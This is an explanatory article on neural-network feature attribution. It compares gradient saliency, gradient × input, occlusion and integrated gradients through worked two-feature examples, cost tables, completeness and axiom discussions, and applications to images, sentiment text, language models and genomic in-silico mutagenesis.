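# Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion: what each attribution method measures and why they disagree

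## Attributions, gradients and baselines

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to it. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion, which researchers introduced between 2013 and 2017, compute such scores for neural networks. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a network trained on retinal photographs may want to know which patch of the retina led to it, and a developer may want to check whether a model relies on something that should be irrelevant. However, the three methods often give different scores for the same prediction of the same network. Their calculations rest on a few shared ideas, and most of the disagreement can be seen in those ideas.

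### The task

A trained network is a fixed function that takes an input x = (x1, …, xn), whose entries are the features, and returns one or more numbers. A classifier returns a score for each class. The user picks one score to explain, f(x), usually that of the class the network predicts. An attribution method then returns one number per feature, which is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. For images, software commonly displays these numbers as a picture called a saliency map, with one value per pixel or region. Terminology varies, and the book chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "feature relevance" and "feature contribution" among the names for much the same thing.

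In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from explanation and causal effect, which people often confuse with it. "Explanation" is a broader term that also covers, for instance, similar cases from the data or rules that approximate the model. A causal effect is what would happen if somebody intervened on a feature. Attributions support causal claims only under assumptions about how the data came about, and studies seldom state these assumptions.

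### Gradients and saliency maps

The gradient of f with respect to xi, written ∂f/∂xi, is the rate at which the output changes when xi alone changes by a very small amount. Its appeal as a measure of importance comes from linear models. If f(x) = b + a1·x1 + … + an·xn, the gradient for xi is the coefficient ai at every input, and analysts routinely read such coefficients as importance. A deep network has no such coefficients, but close to any particular input a linear function approximates it, and the gradients at that input are the coefficients of that function.

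Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make an early saliency map. They trained an image classifier on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and computed the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel. They then took absolute values and kept the largest one among each pixel's colour channels. The whole map requires only a single backward pass through the network. They interpreted the bright pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most, and expected such pixels to lie on the object. The bright pixels do lie on the object to some degree. When Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition, their error was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. Their network had been trained only on image labels, a restriction the winner did not have.

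Dropping the sign has a cost, though. As Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, point out, the absolute value hides whether a pixel counts for the class or against it. The simplest attribution that keeps the sign is gradient × input:

attribution of xi = xi · ∂f/∂xi

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe gradient × input as a first-order approximation, which uses only the slope to estimate how much the output would change if the input were set to zero. The method was first promoted for giving sharper pictures than the gradient alone. Some of that sharpness may come from the photograph itself, since each score includes the pixel's own value, and Ancona and colleagues think it unclear how much. Gradient × input is still a standard point of comparison.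 *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark study on tabular data, includes it alongside integrated gradients but takes absolute values of all scores before comparing them, which removes their signs.

### Where the gradient misleads

Both the gradient and gradient × input depend on the slope of f at one point. A small example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is enough to show what can go wrong. Let ReLU be the function max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and take a network with one input:

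f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network has one input feature, x, and its output equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 2 · 0 = 0. The method assigns no attribution to x, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This happens because of saturation, in which the input has already had its effect and small changes to it no longer change the output.

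Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, found the same effect outside toy functions, in GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They took thirty random photographs and scaled the brightness of each from zero (a black image) up to its actual value, recording the score of the predicted class. The score flattened out for every photograph, and for most it had done so by the time the image reached a fifth of its actual brightness. The softmax, the last step of the network, could explain part of this, because it turns class scores into probabilities, which cannot exceed one. But the scores before the softmax also flattened, as did the activity of the intermediate layers. They hypothesise that training produces the effect, because once a network has learned a feature well, its inputs lie far from the point where the decision would flip, in a region where the slopes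 are small.

One of their photographs shows how this affects a saliency map. The network labelled it "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera and above it. When the researchers blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera. This does not prove that the deleted pixels had no part in the original score, since other pixels may have been enough by themselves. But the background held little that a person would connect with cameras, and the gradients also failed to pick out the relevant pixels in other images.

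The slope can also overstate a contribution. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single ReLU with a bias (a constant added to the unit's input) of −10, so that the output is ReLU(x − 10). Just below x = 10, the gradient is 0, so gradient × input attributes 0 to x. At x = 10.1, the gradient is 1 and the attribution to x jumps to 10.1, about a hundred times the output of 0.1. The remaining −10 is attributed to the bias, which is not a feature.

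### Baselines and completeness

The complaint in both examples, that the score for x did not match what x had done to the output, presupposes a comparison with some other value of x. The input that supplies this value is the baseline, x′, which stands for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame, because calling something a cause implicitly compares what happened with what would have happened without it. A network cannot run with a pixel missing, because every slot of the input must hold some number, so the baseline has to be an ordinary input that represents absence. For photographs it is often a black image. Ancona and colleagues note that this is ambiguous, since a black pixel may be a placeholder for a missing one or may just be black. The DeepLIFT paper calls the baseline the reference.

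Gradient × input also has a baseline, since it implicitly compares the input with zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues observe. The gradient alone has no baseline, which they consider a weakness because the gradient describes only how the output behaves at the input itself. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage for a related reason, which is that choosing one requires the user to commit to a question. Choosing a suitable baseline is difficult, however.

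With a baseline in place one can demand that the books balance. An attribution method satisfies completeness if its scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

A1 + … + An = f(x) − f(x′)

The DeepLIFT paper calls completeness "summation-to-delta". The property puts the scores in the units of the output, which matters most when the output is itself a quantity of interest, as in the example in Sundararajan et al. (2017) of a model that estimates insurance premiums. For the one-input network above, completeness determines the single score, which must be f(2) − f(0) = 1. With two or more features, it determines only the sum of the scores.

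The total also depends on which output we explain. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues' 2016 paper, a network adds two inputs, x1 and x2, and passes the sum through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. At the baseline (0, 0), the output is 0.5. For the input (100, 0), it is practically 1, and x1 receives the whole difference of 0.5. For (100, 100), the output is also practically 1, but the two inputs share the 0.5, so x1's attribution drops to 0.25 although its value is unchanged. If we explain the sum before the sigmoid instead, x1's attribution is 100 in both cases.

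### Small changes and whole contributions

It would be too quick to conclude that the gradient is a bad attribution. Ancona and colleagues argue that it belongs to a different task. They call an attribution "local" if it describes how the output would respond to an infinitely small change around the input, and "global" if it describes the effect of the feature's presence as compared with a baseline. (Other authors use the words differently. For Sarpong and Commey, "local" means that an attribution concerns a single prediction, and in that sense everything discussed here is local.)

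Their example is a linear model of the capital C that two investments will have produced in ten years:

C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar would return nearly ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. Suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Compared with having invested nothing, the first contributes 1.05 × $100,000 = $105,000 and the second 10 × $1,000 = $10,000. (The paper prints the second figure as $1,000, which must be an error, since its total of $115,000 is correct only with $10,000.) The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, although the second ranks higher by gradient. Neither ranking is wrong, and they conflict even though the model is linear.

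| | First investment | Second investment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Gradient (local) | 1.05 | 10 |
| Contribution against a baseline of zero (global) | $105,000 | $10,000 |

Local attributions are the right tool for finding the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. Explaining why the network gave a particular score usually requires global attributions. Ancona and colleagues class gradient × input as global, which is exactly right for a linear model, but on a nonlinear network the method extrapolates from the local slope all the way to a zero input.

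### Three families, and where they agree

Gradient methods compute attributions from the network's ordinary gradients, either at the input or, for integrated gradients, at many points between the baseline and the input. Propagation methods, such as DeepLIFT, start from the output and pass a quantity back layer by layer, using rules that replace the gradient. Perturbation methods, the simplest of which is occlusion, change the input and measure how the output changes.

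On a linear model, occlusion, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give the same result if they use the same baseline. Occlusion resets xi to its baseline value x′i, which changes the output by ai·(xi − x′i). Integrated gradients averages the gradient, which is ai everywhere, and multiplies it by xi − x′i. DeepLIFT passes the difference back through purely linear layers, which multiplies it by the same weights and gives the same number. Ancona and colleagues prove this equivalence for a baseline of zero, where gradient × input also gives the same result. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for smooth enough models, any attribution that satisfies completeness and two further conditions equals gradient × input plus a remainder that vanishes when the model is linear.

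Any disagreement between integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and occlusion must therefore come from nonlinearity or from settings, such as the baseline or the number of pixels removed at a time. Nonlinearity does not always make them disagree. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, all three give the correct score of 1, and only methods that rely on the slope at the input fail. Nonlinearity can make the three disagree only when the function has at least two features.

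### A small network

Sundararajan and colleagues supply a suitable case in the appendix to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, a network with two inputs and three ReLUs:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

The input is (3, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Input (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1) | 0 | 3 |
| ReLU(x2) | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2) | −1 | 1 |
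| Output f | 0 | 1 |

So in a complete attribution, the scores for x1, which raises the output, and x2, which lowers it, must sum to 1 − 0 = 1.

Gradient × input does not do this. At (3, 1), all three ReLUs receive positive values and pass them on unchanged, so the gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. Multiplying the gradients by the inputs gives attributions of 3 and −1, which add up to 2.

The surplus comes from the bias of −1 in the middle of the formula. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that gradient × input adds up exactly to the output in a ReLU network without biases, and that in a network with biases the missing part is each bias multiplied by the gradient with respect to it. Here that is −1 · 1 = −1, and 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. This corrects the sum but does not help with the attribution, because the bias is −1 at both the baseline and the input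 and so cannot be what distinguishes them. The bias sets a threshold. With x2 at 0, the output stays at 0 until x1 has passed 1, yet gradient × input credits x1 at the full rate for all three units. The correction of −1 has to be applied to some feature, and completeness does not determine which, since (2, −1) and (3, −2) both add up to 1.

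## Occlusion: removing an input and measuring the change

Gradient × input goes wrong on the small network because it extrapolates from the slope at one point. Occlusion instead replaces part of the input with a baseline value, runs the network again and takes the change in the output as that part's attribution. It needs only the network's output, so it also works on models whose gradients don't exist or can't be accessed.

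### The grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, asked whether an image classifier that correctly names an object has located it or relies on its surroundings. They used an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They covered part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded the probability of the correct class, and repeated this with the square in other positions. Plotting the probabilities by the square's position gives a map with low values where the square reduced the probability most.

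In a photograph of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, and in one of a dog among people, it was most sensitive to the dog.

The photographs of the car and the people also show why it helps to measure the output. For each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus recorded the activity of one feature map in the fifth layer, a group of units that respond to the same pattern in different places. For each photograph, they chose the map that responded most strongly when nothing was covered. This map responded to text on the car in the first photograph and to the people's faces in the second. Judging by the strongest response inside the network would have given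 the wrong answer about which part of each photograph mattered most to the output.

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network localises objects. Three photographs are weak evidence for such a general claim, although the test does establish what mattered in those three. Their description of the test omits the size of the square and how far it moved each time, both of which affect the map.

### The calculation

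As an attribution method, occlusion runs as follows:

1. Run the network on the unmodified input and record the score f(x).
2. Choose the size of the region to remove, the value that replaces it, and the stride, which is the distance the region moves between one position and the next.
3. Overwrite the region at the first position, run the network on the result and record the new score.
4. Subtract the new score from f(x). A positive difference means that the region had raised the score.
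5. Restore the region, move on by one stride and repeat until the regions have covered the whole input.
6. Assemble the differences into a map. Where regions overlap, a common choice is to give each pixel the average over all the regions that contained it.

Zeiler and Fergus left out the subtraction and plotted the probability with the region occluded, so important regions have low values in their maps. Subtracting that probability from the original one gives important regions high values and makes zero mean "no effect".

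If the region is a single feature, the attribution is

Ai = f(x) − f(x with xi set to x′i)

Ancona and colleagues call this version Occlusion-1 and use zero as the baseline. Image patches can be replaced with values other than grey; Zhou and colleagues used random pixel values in 2014, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016). Both replacements give the network an image unlike the photographs it was trained on.

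### The cost

Each region needs its own forward pass, meaning one run of the network from input to output. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time takes 50,176 passes on top of the one for the unmodified image. Patches barely reduce the number unless the stride grows as well:

| Region (pixels) | Stride (pixels) | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 50,176 |
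| 16 × 16 | 1 | 43,681 |
| 16 × 16 | 8 | 729 |
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 196 |

A gradient map of the same image takes one forward and one backward pass, however many pixels there are.

Occlusion takes little compute when there are few features. In *LiteInception*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) diagnose faults in light aircraft from 15 sensors, each with 2,048 readings per flight. To score the sensors, they set one whole sensor to zero at a time, which takes 15 extra forward passes. Their version of integrated gradients takes 51 forward and backward passes. They also slide a window along the time axis to find when in the flight the fault showed, which takes more passes than scoring whole sensors. They value occlusion as an independent check because their other three attribution methods all depend on gradients.

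### The small network

For f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), occlusion takes two extra passes. The last row of the table shows the result of removing both features together, which is useful for comparison but isn't part of the method.

| Removed | Input to the network | Output | Drop from f(3, 1) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | (3, 0) | 2 | −1 |
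| Both | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The attributions are therefore (1, −1). They add up to 0, but the output is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline, so occlusion does not satisfy completeness.

Both scores are correct. Removing x1 alone lowers the output by 1, and removing x2 alone raises it by 1. But both measurements start from the full input, so they don't add up to the total change from the input to the baseline. Once x2 is gone the output is 2, and removing x1 as well would lower it by 2, but occlusion never measures that step. The sum can fall short more drastically when two inputs can substitute for each other, because both may score zero.

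Occlusion gives the exact effect of removing each input on its own, but these effects may not add up to the total being explained. It can therefore show what the network would do without x1, but it can't reliably divide an insurance premium among the facts about a customer.

### An average gradient along one axis

Occlusion looks like the opposite of a gradient method, but Ancona and colleagues point out that its scores are averages of gradients. They state this for a baseline of zero, and it holds for any baseline:

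Ai = (xi − x′i) × (average of ∂f/∂xi as xi moves from x′i to its actual value and all other features stay where they are)

This follows from the basic rule of calculus that the average slope over an interval, multiplied by the interval's length, equals the total change.

We can check this by hand on the small network. With x2 fixed at 1, the output is ReLU(x1 − 2) for any positive x1. As x1 moves from 0 to 3, the slope is 0 for the first two units and 1 for the last. The average slope is 1/3, so x1 gets 3 · 1/3 = 1. With x1 fixed at 3, the slope for x2 is −1 from 0 to 1, so x2 gets 1 · (−1) = −1. Gradient × input gave x2 the same score because this slope is constant. It gave x1 a score of 3 because it used the slope at the input, which holds for only the last third of the range from 0 to 3.

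Occlusion measures the effect of a finite change instead of the slope at a point, which deals with the saturation problem for any one feature. But it measures that effect with all the other features in place. Here x1 has to exceed 2 before the output changes, although it would only have to exceed 1 if x2 were absent. The score of 1 for x1 is therefore its effect when x2 = 1.

### Patch size

The last row of the table for the small network gives the occlusion score we would get if x1 and x2 were neighbouring pixels covered by one patch. The patch would score 1, while the two pixels' individual scores add up to 0. In general, then, we cannot get a patch's score by adding up its pixels' scores, or get the pixels' scores by dividing up the patch's score.

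A patch that covers the whole image always scores f(x) − f(x′), which satisfies completeness but doesn't show where in the image the evidence lies. A one-pixel patch gives the finest spatial resolution, but it leaves the neighbouring pixels in place, and in a photograph these carry much the same information. When Ancona and colleagues moved grey squares of several sizes over the same image, the attribution map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

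Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, varied the patch size on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They were surprised that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but the positive and negative signs in the single-pixel map were hard to interpret. Larger patches gave smoother maps that showed more clearly which parts of the image counted for or against the class, while very large patches made the maps blurry. They chose 10 × 10 pixels as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

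That is a judgement about how the maps look, and another network or a larger object might need a different size. No size is neutral, because each measures the effect of removing a different amount of the input. The choice is easier when the data come in natural units, such as sensors, words or DNA bases, because the user can remove whole units, but the user must still decide whether to remove one or several at a time.

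### Averaging over plausible replacements

Zintgraf and colleagues were more concerned about the patch's grey fill than its size. Their method, prediction difference analysis, extends one that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008. It tries many replacements for the patch instead of one and averages the network's outputs to estimate what the network would predict if the patch's content were unknown.

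The simplest way to replace a patch is to copy the same position from another photograph, but the copy doesn't depend on the pixels around it. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore fitted a multivariate normal distribution to patches of 14 × 14 pixels and used it to draw the inner 10 × 10 pixels given the border around them. They drew ten replacements at every possible window position, which requires 462,250 runs of the network for a 224 × 224 image. On a graphics processor, one image took 20 minutes with AlexNet, 30 with GoogLeNet and 70 with the 16-layer VGG network.

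They also changed the unit of the score. If p is the probability of the class, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the attribution is

log2(odds with the patch) − log2(odds with the patch unknown)

A score of 1 means that the patch doubled the odds. A fall in probability from 0.5 to 0.33 halves the odds. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 also halves them almost exactly, although the plain difference in probability is only 0.01.

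When the replacements are drawn from the surroundings, a patch scores high only if it matters to the network and is hard to predict from its border. If the patch is predictable, the replacements resemble the original and the output barely changes. In the examples that Zintgraf and colleagues show, these maps were more concentrated on the object than maps made with patches from other photographs. They consider this an improvement, and it is one if the user wants to know what information the patch adds to its surroundings. But the network may still rely on a predictable patch of sky, and this method will give that patch a low score.

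The maps also depend on which output they explain, as in the sigmoid example. For a photograph of an elephant, AlexNet's three most probable classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for these classes looked alike when computed from the outputs before the softmax, but differed when computed from the outputs after it, showing that the ears decided between the classes.

### Leaving out a word

For text, the natural unit to remove is a word. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained networks to classify the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and then erased one word at a time. They measured the effect on the loss L = −log P, where P is the probability of the correct label:

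importance of a word = (L without the word − L) / L

(The paper prints the difference in the opposite order, but its tables fit only this one.) A positive score means the network did worse without the word. In the paper's most accurate network, the top word was "masterpiece", with an average score of 104 over the sentences that contained it. The size of that score should be interpreted with some caution, because L is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and dividing by it inflates the score.

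Negative scores are more useful for finding faults. Erasing "bonehead" from the favourable phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" reduced the loss by 82 per cent. "Lacks" scored −0.88 in a favourable sentence that mentions a film's lack of originality only to excuse it. These cases let Li and colleagues list the constructions that misled the network, including irony and concessions.

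Occlusion is now also used on large language models, partly because there is often no alternative. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes that companies that sell access to a model through a programming interface do not expose its gradients, which leaves perturbation as the option that works with any model. In the version described in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), the user masks or replaces one token (a word or part of a word) or a run of tokens, and measures the change in, for example, the log-probability of a word in the answer. If the interface returns only text, the user must first construct a score to compare. Many implementations replace tokens instead of deleting them, because deletion changes the length of the text and can make it unlike ordinary input. *Interpreto* (2025), a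 software library for explaining language models, includes occlusion and credits it to Zeiler and Fergus.

### Changing a letter of DNA

Geneticists use a form of occlusion called in-silico mutagenesis, which Shrikumar and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Zhou and Troyanskaya. The networks take a DNA sequence and predict a measurable activity, such as how accessible the DNA is to proteins. Each position must hold one of the four bases (A, C, G or T), so instead of blanking it, the method substitutes each of the other three in turn and records the change in the prediction. A sequence of 500 bases needs 1,500 runs (*Cell-type-directed design of synthetic enhancers*). The score is usually the mutant's prediction minus the original's, so a base that supports the activity gets negative scores.

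Each position has three scores, one for each possible replacement. *Basset*, which introduced a network for predicting accessibility, keeps only the largest decrease and the largest increase that any substitution causes. A run of positions with large decreases suggests that the sequence contains a working motif, a short pattern to which a protein binds, that mutations would damage.

Unlike covering part of an image with a grey square, computed mutagenesis has a laboratory equivalent. In saturation mutagenesis, laboratories synthesise every single-base variant of a sequence and measure what each one does. *Basset* presents the computed version as a counterpart to that experiment. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* matches the two more closely. Its experiment measured the activity of 170-base DNA fragments in lung cells, so the computed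 mutagenesis covered a 170-base window around each variant.

The network in the COVID-19 study was AlphaGenome, which Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) present in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. It takes a million bases at once, so mutating every position would require three million runs, and researchers mutate only short windows. Avsec and colleagues used in-silico mutagenesis to find the motifs that control splicing around one exon of a gene. They also compared the network's predictions for single-base changes with the effects of natural variants in people. For variants that affect accessibility in one cell line, predicted and observed effects had a correlation of 0.74. For 17,675 cases in which a variant affects the expression of a gene, the rank correlation was 0.50 but fell to 0.10 when they ignored the signs, so the network predicted the direction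 of these effects much better than their size.

These figures measure the accuracy of AlphaGenome, not of the attribution method. In-silico mutagenesis computes exactly how the network's prediction changes when one base changes, so if the cell responds differently, the error is in the network's prediction.

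## Integrated gradients: averaging the gradient along a path from the baseline

Integrated gradients averages each feature's gradient as all the features move together from the baseline to the input. Occlusion also averages a feature's gradient, but it keeps the other features at their actual values, so its scores need not add up to the total change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to satisfy completeness using only ordinary gradients.

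### The formula

Ai = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. For a photograph and a black baseline, the points on this line are copies of the photograph at every brightness from black to normal. The integral is the average gradient with respect to xi over these points, because the range of α has length 1. The factor in front, xi − x′i, is the change in xi from the baseline to the input, and multiplying by it turns the average rate of change into an amount of change. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline therefore scores zero.

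The one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how averaging deals with saturation. Its slope is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from x = 1 to x = 2. The average slope from 0 to 2 is 1/2, so the attribution to x is 2 · 1/2 = 1, which equals the increase in the output.

### Why the scores add up

Let g(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = f(x′) and g(1) = f(x). As α increases, all the features move at once, each at its own constant speed xi − x′i. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

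g′(α) = (x1 − x′1) · ∂f/∂x1 + … + (xn − x′n) · ∂f/∂xn

We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Each term on the right becomes the integrated-gradients score of one feature. The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is the completeness property.

The proof has to account for the kinks in ReLUs, where the gradient does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that f is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They repair the proof by assuming that there is a limit to how fast f can change, which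 holds for common networks, and that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

That last condition can fail. For f = max(x1, x2), the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the kink, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives this as a case in which integrated gradients is undefined. Inputs on either side of the kink have very different scores. At (1.01, 1), x1 is larger along the path and gets the full 1.01, while at (1, 1.01) x2 gets it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that for networks with ReLU or max functions, there may be no limit to how fast the scores change as the input changes. Two nearly identical images can therefore receive noticeably different maps.

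### The small network

For f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, α). Along it, the output is ReLU(3α − 1 − α) = ReLU(2α − 1), which is 0 until α reaches 1/2 and then rises steadily to 1.

Both gradients are 0 in the first half of the path, and in the second half they are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. The averages are 1/2 and −1/2. Multiplying them by the distances 3 and 1 gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

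| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Only the integrated gradients scores add up to the required total of 1. The score for x2 is half its occlusion score. In the first half of the path, the output stays at 0 even if x2 changes slightly, so the gradient for x2 is 0. Integrated gradients includes this half in its average, but occlusion leaves it out because it starts from the full value of x1.

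### Computing the average

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

Ai ≈ (xi − x′i) · (1/m) · Σ ∂f/∂xi(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. For a translation network they used 100 to 1,000, because that network was highly nonlinear. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are, so for images the method needs far less computation than removing pixels one at a time. The points on the line are also known in advance, so the computer can process many of them together.

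Completeness provides a check on the number of steps. If the scores do not add up to approximately f(x) − f(x′), the user should increase m. With five steps on the small network, three of the five points fall in the active half, so the average gradients are 0.6 and −0.6. The scores are then 1.8 and −0.6, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. With 25 steps, the scores are 1.56 and −0.52, which add up to 1.04. The check only detects errors in the total, so it would miss errors in two features that cancel out.

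Because the scores add up, a user can also group them and read each group's total as a share of the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46 per cent of the score, and all other pairs for −3 per cent. In a related network, several atoms of one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs.

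### The axioms

It is difficult to test an attribution method by experiment. Sundararajan and colleagues write that no test they could think of could separate a fault in the method from a fault in the network or an artefact of altering the data. They therefore began with axioms, conditions that any acceptable method should meet:

- **Sensitivity.** If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature has a score other than zero.
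- **Insensitivity to unused inputs.** A feature on which f does not depend scores zero.
- **Linearity.** If the output of a network is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Completeness.** The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- **Symmetry.** Suppose that swapping two features never changes f. If the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they have equal scores.

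"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also requires implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function always receive the same attributions. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement because gradients depend only on the function.

Gradient × input fails sensitivity because it gives x a score of zero in the saturated one-input network. Occlusion satisfies every property on the list except completeness, so a user who doesn't need the scores to add up has no reason, based on this list, to prefer integrated gradients to occlusion.

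### Other paths

The proof of completeness works for any smooth enough route from the baseline to the input, and each route yields its own attribution method. If γ(α) is the point that the route has reached at α, the score is

Ai = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi(γ(α)) · γi′(α) dα

where γi′(α) is the speed at which xi is moving at that moment. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods. On the small network, moving the features one at a time gives different results from moving them together:

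| Route from (0, 0) to (3, 1) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 2 | −1 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 1 | 0 |
| Straight line | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Every row sums to 1. Occlusion's scores of 1 and −1 also appear in the table, but in different rows, because occlusion gives each feature the score it gets on a route where it moves last.

Economists and game theorists had studied path methods long before, as ways to share costs. In that setting, f(x) is the cost of a project that meets the demands x1, …, xn of several participants, and each attribution is one participant's share of that cost. Integrated gradients is the cost-sharing method that Aumann and Shapley published in 1974, applied to networks.

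To justify choosing integrated gradients over other methods, Sundararajan and colleagues cited a theorem that Friedman published in 2004 as proof that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, insensitivity to unused inputs, linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, is the only path that respects symmetry. If two interchangeable features have different values somewhere along a path, one can construct a function that changes only on that stretch, and the two features will receive unequal scores. They acknowledged that averages over several paths also satisfy the axioms. One such average is the Shapley value, which averages over all the orders in which the features can move one at a time from the baseline to the input.

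### Testing the uniqueness claim

Both parts of the argument have gaps. Friedman's theorem is about costs, and it assumes that they never fall when somebody demands more and that no participant's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neither assumption fits a neural network, because the output can fall as an input rises and the appropriate score for an input can be negative.

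Without these assumptions, paths that double back are allowed. Lerma and Lucas illustrate path methods with the function f = x1 · x2 on paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because when a path doesn't double back, the score of x1 is the area under it in the unit square and the score of x2 is the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so each feature gets 0.5.

The path can also go once around the square (right, up, left and down) before going right and up to (1, 1). On the leftward stretch, x1 falls from 1 to 0 while x2 is 1, so the score of x1 drops by 1. The score of x2 rises by 1 each of the two times x2 increases, because x1 is 1 both times. The final scores are −1 for x1 and 2 for x2. They add up to 1, as they must, but x1 has a negative score even though the output never falls when x1 rises. Monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, cannot produce this result,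 and neither can an average of them. Lundstrom and colleagues use a counterexample of this kind to show that the claim is false as it stands. They leave open whether a method that does not use paths could also satisfy the four axioms. Two other uniqueness claims, both from 2020, use results from cost sharing in the same way, and the same objection applies to them.

They fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which states that if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input, no feature has a negative score. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with linearity, completeness and insensitivity to unused inputs are averages of monotone path methods. For smooth functions, the proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the total non-decreasing, applies Friedman's theorem to that total and then subtracts the linear part.

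Lerma and Lucas found a different gap in the symmetry argument. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. For any other pair, the path can bend. For example, a rule that takes the straight line to (1, 1) but moves x1 first on the way to (3, 1) would satisfy the axiom, and on the small network it would return (2, −1) instead of (1.5, −0.5). Lerma and Lucas give a formula for such a path, but they regard it as artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line, which remains the simplest choice.

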